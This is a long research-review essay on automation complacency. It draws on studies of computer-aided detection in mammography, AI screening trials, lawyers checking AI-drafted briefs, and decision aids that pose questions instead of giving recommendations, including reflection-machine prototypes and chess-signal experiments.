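Computer-aided detection (CAD) was used to mark mammograms long before the current generation of AI. Its marks served almost entirely to direct radiologists' attention to parts of the image, without offering a diagnosis. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) starts with data from a British trial of one such tool. Fifty readers had judged 180 cases both with and without the tool, and on average it had made no significant difference to their accuracy.

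That average could not show what happened when the tool failed, because the trial contained only about 16 cancers that the tool had missed. Alberdi and colleagues built a new set of 60 cases. Thirty contained cancer, and the tool had missed 20 of those, either by marking the wrong place or by marking nothing. Twenty readers judged the set with the tool's output. They recalled only 52% of the women with cancer for further tests. This was so low that the researchers wondered whether the cases were too hard, so they gave the same scans to 19 other readers without the tool.

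| Cancers | Recalled by readers with the tool | Recalled by readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked correctly (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Unmarked (9) | 21% | 46% |

The cases were hard, and after consulting six experienced readers, the researchers judged that six of the cancers were probably undetectable on a mammogram. Even with those six excluded, readers with the tool recalled only 33% of the cancers it had not marked, compared with 54% for readers without it.

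The 25-point gap for unmarked cancers may overstate the effect of the missing marks. The researchers had not planned the second group, so they could not assign readers to the groups at random. Readers without the tool also did nine points better on the correctly marked cancers, where the tool should have helped the other group. That difference was not statistically significant, but it may mean that the second group was more skilled or more willing to recall women in general. They did recall slightly more healthy women, 14% against 10%. Subtracting the nine points leaves a gap of 16, which is a crude correction but probably a fairer estimate of the effect.

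All 20 readers in the first group had used the tool in the earlier trial and knew it caught most cancers. The researchers did not tell them that it would do much worse this time. This makes the test unlike work in an ordinary clinic, but a good test of how people use a tool they have learned to trust. Only ten returned the questionnaire afterwards. Four of them thought the tool had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful.

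Complacency may not explain all of these results. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that some readers may have stopped searching early, while others noticed something ambiguous but decided it was harmless because the tool hadn't marked it. The second group did look properly, so their behavior is much closer to anchoring. Recall decisions alone can't distinguish the two. The absence of marks also helped with healthy women, as readers with the tool correctly cleared 94% of the unmarked healthy cases, compared with 88% without it.

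Later experiments have repeatedly found the same pattern, which is called the "over-reliance effect". *The message matters* summarises this work as showing that a correct mark reduces missed cancers, but that when the mark is absent or in the wrong place, people miss more cancers than they would with no aid.

Two changes to the procedure seem to help. Kunar found that people missed fewer targets overall, with no rise in false alarms, when they searched first and saw the marks afterwards. Letting them choose when to see the marks worked less well because few used the option. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, tested warnings. Telling participants about the tool's drawbacks had no effect in the first experiment, but a stronger warning with fuller instructions reduced over-reliance in a second, and again in a third where targets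 were rarer. These were all short experiments, and the effect of a warning may fade over 2,000 scans in which it never turns out to matter.

*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca, 2026) describes a simulation in which 231 emergency physicians read chest X-rays alone and then saw an AI system's marks. The physicians initially missed a subtle collapsed lung in 339 readings, and they ordered a CT scan in 62% of those after the AI alert. But the researchers included only X-rays that the AI had read correctly, so the study could not test whether physicians become complacent when the AI misses something.

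### Two decades of marks in US clinics

The test sets contained a far higher proportion of cancers than any clinic sees, which could have changed how people searched. Data from ordinary practice can be used to check the results, though less precisely. CAD spread quickly in the United States after Medicare, the federal insurance programme, raised payments for it in 2002. By 2008, radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

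In 2007, Fenton, Taplin and Carney published an early assessment of computer-aided detection (CAD) in mammography, covering 43 clinics between 1998 and 2002. Clinics that adopted CAD found 4.15 cancers per 1,000 mammograms before it and 4.20 after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Overall accuracy was lower with CAD than without (0.871 against 0.919, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). Ridley reports in *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* that biopsies also increased, with no clear improvement in the detection of invasive cancer.

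The earlier results came from film mammograms read by radiologists who were new to computer-aided detection (CAD). Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that the radiologist flagged, was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change these results.

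One part of the study comes closer to testing complacency. Among 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. Comparing radiologists with themselves removes differences in skill, which the 2004 experiment could not do. Lehman and colleagues still advise caution because this was a subgroup analysis, and the confidence interval for the odds ratio was wide (0.29 to 0.97). The same radiologists may also have seen different kinds of patients at different clinics.

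CAD may have brought no benefit because radiologists who had dismissed thousands of false marks also dismissed correct ones. On the most optimistic estimate, CAD would help a radiologist find one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and the radiologist would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to find it. The lack of benefit is therefore consistent with radiologists having stopped looking at unmarked areas, but it doesn't show that they had.

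CAD was still useful where two people normally read each scan, because it could replace one of them. In *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography*, Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 31,057 women at three English centres and found that one reader with CAD detected virtually the same proportion of cancers as two readers. The random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a comparison of clinics.

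### What the AI screening trials found

Current systems are much more accurate than CAD, and the best trial of one produced good results. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI marked suspicious findings and gave each scan a risk score that determined whether one radiologist or two would read it, according to Lund University. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the scans in the AI group went to a single reader and that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44.3%. Screening with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 for standard screening.

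A higher detection rate does not rule out complacency, because an aid could reveal many easy cancers while readers missed a few more of the unmarked ones. Interval cancers are a better test. These are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. If radiologists had become complacent, interval cancers should have become more common.

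*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference is about 11 women in each group of 53,000 and could be chance. But the trial had set out to show that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the upper end of the confidence interval was an 18% increase. Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI, at 80.5% against 73.8%, and radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

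This is strong evidence that the arrangement as a whole works at least as well as two radiologists and takes much less of their time. It does not show whether radiologists searched low-scoring scans less carefully. They may have, and the AI may have found enough extra cancers to more than make up for it. A health service could reasonably accept that trade-off, but it would still want to know about any loss of attention, which would do more harm if the AI became less accurate.

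Studies with weaker designs have found similar results elsewhere. After Denmark's screening programme introduced AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 scans, and recalls fell by about a fifth. In a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. But *Nationwide real world implementation of AI* (2025) notes that the radiologists chose when to use it, so the two groups of scans may have differed from the start. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* counts only one randomised trial that has shown increased detection, and that trial tested one system in one country. No trial has yet reported results on deaths.

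The review also warns against assuming that a system will perform equally well in a new clinic. Google's system needed its threshold reset when British sites began running it live, because the scans differed from those in the earlier test. Radiologists who had learned under the old conditions to trust the system when it flagged nothing would have been in much the same position as Alberdi's readers.

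### Which cases a human still sees

AI triage changes how often a reviewer sees cancer. Suppose 6 of 1,000 women screened have cancer, and the AI sends 100 scans to two readers and 900 to one. If 5 of the cancers are among the 100, the two readers see one cancer in every 20 scans, while the single reader sees one in 900. These figures are invented, but any triage system that works will make cancer more common in the first group of scans and rarer in the second.

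The arrangement puts human effort where it is most likely to be useful, which is probably a large part of why MASAI did well. It also leaves the single reader with a long run of healthy scans, a reason to expect the next one to be healthy, and no second radiologist to catch an oversight. Some screening designs go further and let the AI clear low-risk scans without human review. This removes reader complacency for those scans, but it also means that screening misses every cancer the AI scores too low, because no radiologist can catch the error.

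*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* distinguishes triage from two other uses of AI: showing its marks to radiologists while they read, and using it as an independent second reader. Independent second reading protects the human reading best. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the GEMINI study, in which the first human readers never saw the AI's opinion. They couldn't be reassured by the absence of a mark, though they could still relax, knowing that another check would follow.

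The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD paired one radiologist with an AI reader. The pair found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls. Reading scans without seeing the AI's assessment evidently need not reduce accuracy, but it takes more time because the radiologist has to search every scan in full.

### Legal drafts that look finished

A radiologist using an AI system still has the original scan in front of them, but a lawyer using a chatbot often starts from a finished draft and has to find the cases behind it before checking it.

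Two randomised trials show why lawyers would still want such drafts. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave law students realistic legal tasks, with or without GPT-4. The students with GPT-4 worked much faster on every task, but their work was only slightly and inconsistently better.

In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025) then tested two newer tools: o1-preview, a general OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, and Vincent AI, a legal product that retrieves real legal sources and bases its answers on them. Law students completed six tasks with one tool or neither. This time both tools improved quality and significantly raised productivity in five of the six tasks, by roughly 38% to 115% with Vincent AI and 34% to 140% with o1-preview.

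The tools differed in how much invented material reached the finished work. Students who used o1-preview produced deeper analysis but also handed in some invented content. Students who used Vincent AI, which retrieves its sources, handed in about as much invented content as students who had no AI. This counts in favour of retrieval tools, and it shows that the error rate of AI-assisted legal work depends on the tool.

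What these students handed in depended on two things, how often the tool invented something and how often the student failed to catch it. Better tools reduce the first and may increase the second. Suppose one tool puts 10 false citations into every 100 briefs and its wary users miss 20% of them, so that 2 survive. A better tool puts in only 2, but its users have stopped checking and miss 80%, so 1.6 survive. The tool has become five times as reliable and the briefs have hardly improved. (Nobody has measured these rates in practising lawyers, and the students had no client and no judge to worry about.)

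Verification can also take more time than the tool saves. For a brief with 30 citations, confirming that each case exists might take a minute per case, or half an hour in all. Reading enough of each case to confirm that it supports the sentence in the brief might take ten minutes, or five hours in all. If the tool saved four hours of drafting, the full check would take longer than that. The half-hour check would catch invented cases, which courts have sanctioned lawyers for citing, but it would miss a real case that does not support the sentence.

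Fluent writing makes a less thorough check feel sufficient. When a junior colleague writes a memo, confused prose and badly formatted citations often accompany careless research, so a senior lawyer can use them to decide what to check closely. But a language model writes as smoothly about an invented case as about a real one. A lawyer who relies on prose and formatting will find nothing wrong and will have some reason to feel they have checked the memo.

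An invented citation leads to a commission error, but the reviewer has failed to check, just as with an unmarked scan. Drafts can also cause omission errors when the model leaves out a decision that defeats the argument, since checking the listed citations will not reveal the missing one.

### What knowledge workers say about their own checking

Outside medicine and law there is less direct evidence. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work, from social workers to programmers. Each gave three examples of using it and described how much critical thinking they had done. Al-Sibai (2025) reports in *Study Finds That People Who Entrust Tasks to AI Are Losing Critical Thinking Skills* that people who trusted the AI's accuracy more said they had thought less critically, while those who trusted it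 less said they had checked its output more carefully. The researchers also describe a shift from carrying out tasks to overseeing them.

An attention account of complacency predicts this result, and the range of jobs makes it a useful addition to the mammography experiments. But the association could have other explanations. People may trust AI most with routine tasks that need little thought anyway, and the researchers did find the lack of engagement particularly in routine or lower-stakes work. Careful checking could also reduce trust in the tool, since people who check carefully will find more errors.

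The headline of Al-Sibai's article goes further than any of this. A single survey cannot show that people are losing an ability over time, and Lee and colleagues did not test anyone's ability. They argue that users who get too little practice may end up "atrophied and unprepared," but they did not measure this. Even as a record of checking, the answers depend on what respondents remember and what they count as critical thinking. A worker who skimmed a report and passed on a false figure would not have known to mention the mistake unless someone else had found it.

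## How aids that ask questions are built

Reviewers check less when they expect to find nothing wrong, and warnings have only sometimes changed that. Some designers have instead changed what the user has to do. Their designs range from a 30-second delay to software that turns a patient's record into questions about the treatment. All of them are meant to get the expert to think about the case as well as the machine's answer.

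### Starting from the case

Consider a surgeon deciding how to treat a patient with chronic back pain. If the screen opens with "surgery, 60% chance of success", the surgeon's task becomes working out whether the record supports surgery, which is the backward reasoning that Zhang described. Reasoning forward, the surgeon would start from the pain, the earlier operations and the patient's wishes, think of treatments that might suit, and then compare them. Miller sets out the difference for a diagnosis roughly like this:

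| Step in the reasoning | Recommendation with an explanation | Evidence for and against |
|---|---|---|
| What needs explaining | The machine's diagnosis | The patient's symptoms |
| Possible explanations | Ways the machine might have reached it | Diseases that could cause them |
| Evidence | Information about the model | Findings for and against each disease |
| Final judgement | Why the machine gave this diagnosis | How likely each disease is |

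A doctor could complete every step in the middle column, understand the software very well, and still not know what is wrong with the patient.

Miller cites a 2003 study by Rudolph in which the trainee anaesthetists who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept every option open did not do much better. A recommendation supplies a conclusion but doesn't prompt people to look for evidence against it.

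Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, put more weight on mental effort. They draw on dual-process theory, which divides thinking into fast, automatic judgement and slow analysis. Because analysis is tiring, they argue, people rarely assess each explanation the AI gives. They act on a general impression of how good the AI is, and simply seeing an explanation can make it seem more competent. On this account, a tool has to interrupt this reliance on a general impression at the moment of decision.

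Miller is wary of treating intuition as a flaw, citing research in which it beat methodical hypothesis-testing in gastroenterology diagnoses. An interruption that helps a novice could therefore disrupt a specialist's good fast judgement.

### Delays and locked answers

Cognitive forcing came from medicine, where it included checklists, diagnostic time-outs and asking the doctor to rule out an alternative explicitly. Buçinca and colleagues adapted it to AI using a task that needed no expertise. Participants saw a photo of a meal, chose which ingredient to remove to cut the most carbohydrate, and then chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each time from a list of about ten. A simulated AI listed the ingredients in the photo and its top four substitutions, with the estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavour match for each.

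The three forcing designs kept this output and changed only when it appeared. In the "on demand" version, participants had to click a button to see it. In "update", they made their own choice first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could revise. In "wait", they saw a message for 30 seconds saying that the AI was processing the image before the output appeared.

Of these versions, only "update" requires an answer. A participant in the "wait" version could ignore the task for the 30 seconds, and one in the "on demand" version could click immediately every time. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) addresses this with a lock that opens once the user has visibly engaged with the task. It compares this lock with one that opens after a similar delay whatever the user does, which should separate the value of engagement from the value of extra time. However, software can register only behaviour, and someone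 in a hurry may learn what behaviour opens the lock.

### Evidence on both sides

Miller's evaluative AI still contains a prediction model. In the skin-lesion example, it uses the same image and patient details as a conventional tool would. The software can estimate a probability for each of the seven possible conditions and highlight those with probabilities close to the highest, without displaying the numbers. The user then picks a condition, reads the findings for and against it, and weighs them alongside any information the software lacks.

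"Weight of evidence", one of the methods that Miller suggests for producing those lists, has a simple mathematical form. For a finding *e* and a diagnosis *h*, the weight is

log [ P(*e* | *h*) / P(*e* | not *h*) ].

The top of the fraction is how often the finding appears when the diagnosis is right, and the bottom is how often it appears when the diagnosis is wrong. Suppose scarring appears in 60% of carcinomas and 20% of other lesions. The ratio is 3, so scarring has a weight of log 3 in favour of carcinoma. If itching appears in 10% of carcinomas and 30% of other lesions, its weight is −log 3, and the two findings cancel out. (These percentages are invented.)

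If the findings occur independently within each group, a user can calculate the model's probability by adding the findings' weights to the logarithm of the starting odds and converting the total to a probability. A display with exact weights therefore lets the user work out a recommendation. A plain list without weights makes this harder, but the user then has to guess whether scarring matters more than itching.

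Miller admits that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too.

### Explanations phrased as questions

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, made a smaller change. Their system classifies a statement's logic as valid or flawed and turns the information behind that classification into a question. The user must then decide whether the conclusion follows. In a test with 204 people, which used socially divisive statements and a system that was always correct, the questions helped people spot flawed logic.

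Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of advice for designers, gives an example. The example statement is that government action can't bring about equality of opportunity, because Britain's 2010 Equality Bill was repealed. The system asks whether one bill's failure means other government actions would fail too.

That is a good question about the logic, but it is leading, because its wording leaves little doubt about the expected answer. It also draws attention away from the premise, so a reader could answer correctly and still believe something false. The premise is wrong because the bill became the Equality Act 2010, which Parliament has not repealed.

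The same method also works in medicine. *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an explanation that a patient has flu because they have a headache. Rephrased as a question, this becomes "If the patient has a headache, does it follow that they have the flu?" Most doctors would accept the explanation less readily after reading the question.

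### The reflection machine

Fischer, Haselager and colleagues have worked for several years on a "reflection machine", an extra component that questions the user of a decision-support system about the case and the system's advice. *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2026) describes their latest method, which has three steps.

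First, the decision-support system reads the patient's record and predicts how well each treatment would work.

Second, a technique called LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) estimates how much each item in the record contributed to the prediction. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the record, runs the prediction model on all of them, and fits a simple sum to the results:

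prediction ≈ *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is an item in the record, such as an earlier operation, and each *w* is how much that item raised the prediction, or lowered it if *w* is negative. Copies that closely resemble the real patient count for more in the fit, so the sum describes how the model behaves for patients like this one and may be a poor guide to how it behaves for others.

Third, the software inserts the prediction and the items for and against it into a prompt for a language model. In the researchers' example, the model is told to ask why the clinician would choose this treatment despite the reasons against it. One resulting question was why the clinician would "prioritize conservative care" (treatment without surgery) despite concerns about the patient's recovery expectation, earlier surgery and neuromuscular conditions.

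The clinician then has to think of an answer. In *Questioning AI*, Fischer (2024) imagined a system that would also use the answer. For example, a physician could correct an exaggerated pain score and see how the prediction changed.

The team's prototype for clinicians is simpler. It copies a decision-support system for chronic low back pain that has been in clinical use for several years, and shows bar charts of how likely each of three treatments is to succeed. It also displays one of five questions below the charts. The researchers wrote these questions in advance instead of using a language model, and the software fills in details from the patient's record.

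One of the five asks whether something about the patient could change. The clinician selects a treatment, such as surgery, and chooses whether to look for a higher or lower predicted effectiveness. The software then calculates predictions for every possible combination of patient details and looks for the smallest change with the largest effect on the prediction. In the researchers' example, it found the patient's expectation of recovery. The prototype asked whether this could be changed from "no" to "yes", and added that the expected effectiveness of surgery would then rise from 23.40% to 46.32%.

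This could easily lead to something useful, such as a conversation about why the patient is so pessimistic, or a course of therapy before any decision on surgery. But the 23-point rise only describes how the model's prediction changes when someone edits the record, and a question that quotes two decimal places doesn't make that obvious. If pessimistic patients do worse partly because their backs are worse and they know it, making them more optimistic would improve the prediction more than the result of the operation.

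The charts also let the clinician see the machine's answer along with the question. The reflection machine therefore adds questions to an aid that still gives recommendations, and the clinician may already have begun to anchor on the machine's answer. Another of the five questions asks whether the prediction has changed the clinician's initial judgement, which helps only if the clinician had formed one.

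### Ten subjects for a question

To decide what such a system should ask about, Fischer and colleagues combined two existing collections. One was a set of Socratic question types that teachers use to make students examine their own reasoning. The other was a bank of more than 50 questions that people commonly ask about AI systems. The result was ten subjects, shown here with sample questions adapted from the paper:

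| Subject | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Case information | When did the patient have the earlier operation? |
| Relevance of the data | Does this symptom matter in this case? |
| Dataset | Do the training data leave out something relevant? |
| Causal structure of the recommendation | Does this diagnosis follow from this symptom? |
| Alternatives | Could the patient have another condition? |
| The user's assumptions | What are you taking for granted? |
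| Preferences of those affected | Does the patient strongly prefer one treatment? |
| Consequences | Could this treatment have unintended effects? |
| Possible changes | Would stopping smoking first make surgery more likely to work? |
| Model behaviour | Would you suggest the same treatment if the patient were five years older? |

The subjects need different amounts of machinery. LIME can supply material for questions about relevance, and altering the patient's details can supply it for questions about possible changes or the model's behaviour. Questions about assumptions and preferences need no data at all. (One education researcher suggested putting the taxonomy on a staff-room poster.)

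Not all ten support forward reasoning either. Asking when the patient had an earlier operation directs the clinician back to the patient, but asking whether the diagnosis follows from the symptom still starts from the machine's answer, even though it invites doubt about that answer.

An orthopaedic surgeon and an orthopaedic researcher reviewed the list and saw no obvious gaps. They thought questions could counteract the habits a doctor picks up from seeing similar patients all day, but added that questions should help rather than irritate. The paper did not test whether any of the questions improve decisions.

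### What six spine clinicians said

Fischer and colleagues showed the back-pain prototype to six clinical spine experts and interviewed them at work. The clinicians generally did not think the questions would help them much. They already routinely asked about earlier operations, and they thought the patient's age mattered less than the prototype's question implied.

They saw more use for the questions when someone was tired or inexperienced. A question might remind a clinician to check something late in the day, or help a novice understand how the system works and so rely on it less blindly. For example, the system lowers the predicted success of surgery for a patient who has had an earlier operation, but an operation 20 years ago may hardly matter. A novice who looks up the date will know to treat the prediction with caution.

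The researchers drew five features of a useful question from the interviews:

- It fits the context.
- It raises something outside the clinician's standard reasoning.
- The clinician can answer it and act on the answer.
- It comes at the right time.
- It doesn't demand too much.

The second feature is especially hard to achieve with LIME. LIME identifies the factors that most affected the prediction, and a specialist probably knows to check most of those already. The factors a specialist is more likely to overlook may not be in the record, in which case the software can't find them. The orthopaedic reviewers of the taxonomy noticed the same difficulty and suggested asking experts how they reason about such cases.

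Six opinions are not enough to show whether the questions work. The clinicians may always consider earlier operations, as they say, but their remark about the end of the day suggests they may overestimate how consistently they do so. Fischer and colleagues want to measure users' thinking as well as their final decisions. They have proposed a questionnaire with items such as whether the system helped the user compare options, but they have not yet validated it and did not use it in these interviews.

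### Where the design breaks

When the researchers let a language model write the questions, a few mentioned variables that were not in the patient dataset, such as haemoglobin levels. A question like "Why operate despite the low haemoglobin?" would seem to come from the record, so the clinician might waste time looking for the result or, worse, believe it. Both Fischer in 2024 and the taxonomy paper in 2025 had advised against using language models because their output could be unreliable. The 2026 method uses one anyway because questions written in advance are hard to adapt to new tasks.

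The team suggests reducing such errors with retrieval, which gives the model relevant documents. This might make the questions medically sounder, but a textbook passage about haemoglobin would not show that this patient has no haemoglobin result. Checking each variable in a question against the list of items in the record would catch the error more directly.

A question can steer the clinician's answer even when its data are correct. Questions written from the example prompt always challenge the treatment the system recommends, so they raise doubts about right recommendations as well as wrong ones. Suppose the system is right for 80 patients out of 100, and the questions lead the clinician to switch to the right treatment in 30% of the other 20 cases, which helps 6 patients. If the questions also lead the clinician to reject 5% of the right recommendations, 4 patients get the wrong treatment,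 and the net gain is 2 patients. If that rate is 10%, 8 patients get the wrong treatment, and there is a net loss of 2.

Fischer and colleagues recommend that designers write questions together with experts, partly because a leading question can push someone towards a bad decision. Designers can also let the user choose the kind of challenge. *Dialogical AI for Cognitive Bias Mitigation in Medical Diagnosis* (Guiducci, Saulle and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot with three roles that a clinician can select. A "Framework Coach" guides structured reasoning, a "Socratic Guide" asks probing questions, and a "Red Team Partner" presents alternatives supported by evidence. The team has tried it in a small pilot at a surgical centre in Tuscany but has not yet run a randomised trial. Letting clinicians choose the role makes the tool less likely to steer them, but a clinician who feels sure of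 a wrong diagnosis has little reason to select the Red Team Partner.

Questions can also become routine. In *Supporting Reflection and Forward Looking Reasoning*, a poster on the project, Fischer et al. (2026) expect that people might abandon the tool if it keeps asking the same things or doesn't make them think. If a hospital required an answer, users couldn't abandon the tool, and some would probably type "considered" and move on, leaving a record of reflection that never took place. Fischer et al. suggest adapting the questions to each user and hope that reflection will become a habit, although users might instead come to depend on the prompts.

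Finally, answering takes time, which is the main constraint according to the poster. If a clinician spent 30 seconds on each of the prototype's five questions, 20 patients would take an extra 50 minutes. *Calibrating Reliance on Decision Support Systems* (Fischer, 2024) leaves open how often a system can ask questions before it becomes a nuisance.

Asking questions only when a case seems to need them is the obvious remedy, but clinicians might then take the absence of a question as reassurance, just as some radiologists seem to have done with unmarked mammograms. For example, the prototype's question about age points out that a patient of 47 is close to the threshold of 50. If a system asked it only for such patients, clinicians would soon learn that a question signals a possible problem.

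## What happened when questions were tested against recommendations

An ideal test of whether questions lead to better decisions than answers would have comparable experts judge the same cases with help from the same machine, varying only whether it asks questions or gives answers. All the existing comparisons fall short of this in some way. The aids usually differ in several ways at once, and most participants weren't experts in the task.

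### Auditors judging the risk of fraud

Few auditors have much experience of fraud by a client's managers, which makes it a natural subject for a decision aid. *Reliance on Decision Aids* (Eining et al., 1997) compared four groups of auditors. One group had no aid, one had a checklist, one saw a suggested assessment from a statistical model, and one worked through the case in a dialogue with an expert system (a program that applies rules drawn from specialists' knowledge).

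The statistical aid was a logit model, which adds up warning signs and converts the total into a probability:

log [*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Here *p* is the probability of fraud, each *x* is 1 if a warning sign is present and 0 if it isn't, and each *b* is the weight of that sign. In an invented example where *b*₀ is −3 and every sign has a weight of 1, a company with no warning signs has a 5% probability of fraud. One sign raises it to 12%, two to 27% and three to 50%. The auditor receives the result but doesn't help calculate it.

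The researchers looked at how well the auditors distinguished between companies with different levels of fraud risk. An auditor who rates every client six out of ten isn't distinguishing between them at all, even if six is the right average. Auditors with the expert system did best, and they also chose more consistent audit procedures afterwards. Auditors with the statistical score came next, ahead of those with the checklist or no aid.

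This is good evidence, from people in the right profession, that involving auditors helps, but it is much weaker evidence for asking questions and withholding the answer. The checklist was the closest thing in the experiment to an aid that only asks questions, and it performed worse than a score alone. One likely reason is that a checklist leaves auditors to decide how much each answer matters. Three worrying answers out of forty may look like a good result, even if those three matter most.

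The expert system also differed in purpose from most question-style aids. Eining et al. wanted a system that auditors would rely on more, because auditors often ignored aids that would have improved their decisions. No group had the dialogue without the system's advice, so the experiment can't show how much the dialogue contributed. Some of the gain may have come from better knowledge built into the expert system than into the statistical model.

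### Chess players who saw a flag or a move

Chess allows a closer comparison, because software can judge almost any move and players trust it. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, from the business school INSEAD and the University of Pennsylvania, recruited about 300 players from 55 countries. The players ranged from amateurs to professionals, and 36 held official master titles. The researchers describe the results in INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* RealKM's *What form should AI-driven advice take?* (2026) identifies the underlying working paper as *Action vs. attention signals for human-ai collaboration* (2025).

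The players played full games under three conditions. In some games, the software showed them the best move at certain critical moments, which the researchers call an "action signal". In others, it told them when they had reached such a moment but did not suggest a move (an "attention signal"). In the rest, they had no help.

Seeing the best move (an action signal) helped players most on that move. Seeing only the flag (an attention signal) also helped, though by less. On the moves that followed, players did better after an attention signal, but after an action signal they made more mistakes, took longer to decide and struggled to regain their rhythm. The researchers call this drop in performance the "uncharted waters" effect and attribute it to reduced effort. One player said, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating."

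Both signals still did better than no help, so the later mistakes don't make action signals harmful overall. Which signal is better depends on how many unaided decisions follow and how long the effect lasts. Suppose showing a move is worth 10 points at the critical moment but costs 1 point on every later move, while a flag is worth 6 points and adds half a point on every later move. After two more moves, the totals are 8 for the action signal and 7 for the flag. After three, they are 7 and 7.5, and the flag is ahead. (The researchers' summary gives no figures for these gains and losses, so the numbers are only an illustration.)

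The chess result is a better guide to expert review that involves a long sequence of connected decisions than to review of separate cases. An intensive care doctor who accepts a treatment plan in the morning has to deal with its consequences all day. A radiologist who accepts a grade for one mammogram moves on to a different woman's, where the last decision makes little difference.

Expert players made much better use of the flags. For them, attention signals delivered over 70% of the benefit of action signals, while less experienced players often needed more explicit help. Once a flag shows that there is something to find, a master can usually find it, while a beginner may study the position for ten minutes and still play the wrong move. A flag on a mammogram should likewise be more useful to someone who can recognise an early cancer once they look in the right place.

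It is unclear whether the 70% refers to the flagged move or to the whole game, and we can't tell how much the experts gave up without knowing the size of the full benefit. If the best move raises an expert's chance of winning by 2 percentage points, a flag that delivers 70% of that benefit falls 0.6 points short. If the full benefit is 20 points, the flag falls 6 points short.

### Good advice that the player can't follow up

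Reduced effort may not fully explain the drop in performance. A chess engine chooses the best move assuming that perfect moves will follow, but a human player may not be able to make them. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) worked out what an assistant should recommend if it accounts for this limitation.

They treat the game as a Markov decision process, a sequence of decisions in which what happens next depends only on the current position and the chosen move. The assistant may override the player's move only a limited number of times. Let *V*(*s*) be the result that this player can expect from position *s* when making every later move alone. If the assistant may step in only once, it should choose the move that leads to the position with the highest *V*. That may not be the engine's choice:

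| | Expected score with perfect play afterwards | Expected score with the player's own play afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Move A** | 95% | 45% |
| **Move B** | 75% | 60% |

In this invented example, an engine would recommend move A, but the player does better with move B because A leads to a position that only an engine can win.

Narayanan and colleagues used records of many human games to estimate how people play and how well they do from different positions. They tested the resulting advice with 20 players over 600 games, and it significantly improved the performance of low- and mid-skill players. For high-skill players, it did as well as advice from Stockfish, the strongest chess engine. That fits the explanation, since strong players are better at following up a strong move.

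The two explanations for the "uncharted waters" effect have different remedies. Withholding the answer makes sense if players stop thinking when they see it, while giving a different answer makes sense if the original one leads them into positions they can't handle. Poulidis and colleagues report that players decided quickly when shown a move, which supports reduced effort, but also took longer over the moves that followed, as anyone might in an unfamiliar position. Players may well have both thought less and ended up in positions they couldn't handle.

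Doctors can face the same difficulty. Software might recommend the drug with the best results across many hospitals, but a ward that rarely uses it may be slow to notice its side effects. A drug with slightly worse results could then be the better recommendation if the staff know it well.

The chess experiment by Poulidis and colleagues also leaves out the problem that motivated most question-style aids, because its advice was extremely accurate and following it at the flagged move was nearly always right. The experiment shows that good advice can do harm afterwards, but not whether players would handle a wrong flag better than a wrong recommended move.

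### Flawed arguments and meals

Danry and colleagues compared their questions with conventional explanations, which told people which conclusions followed from which premises, and with giving no feedback. People were better at recognising logically flawed statements with the questions than with either alternative. The task didn't require professional training, and participants didn't have to sign off on their judgments.

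The system was always right, so anyone who believed its explanations would have done very well. The people who did worse with explanations must therefore have doubted or misunderstood some of them, and the questions seem to have reduced this under-reliance. This is plausible for socially divisive statements, since people may resist being told that an argument they agree with is flawed, but concede the point when they work it out themselves. The experiment did not test what happens when the system is wrong. A leading question based on a wrong classification could mislead people just as a wrong answer could.

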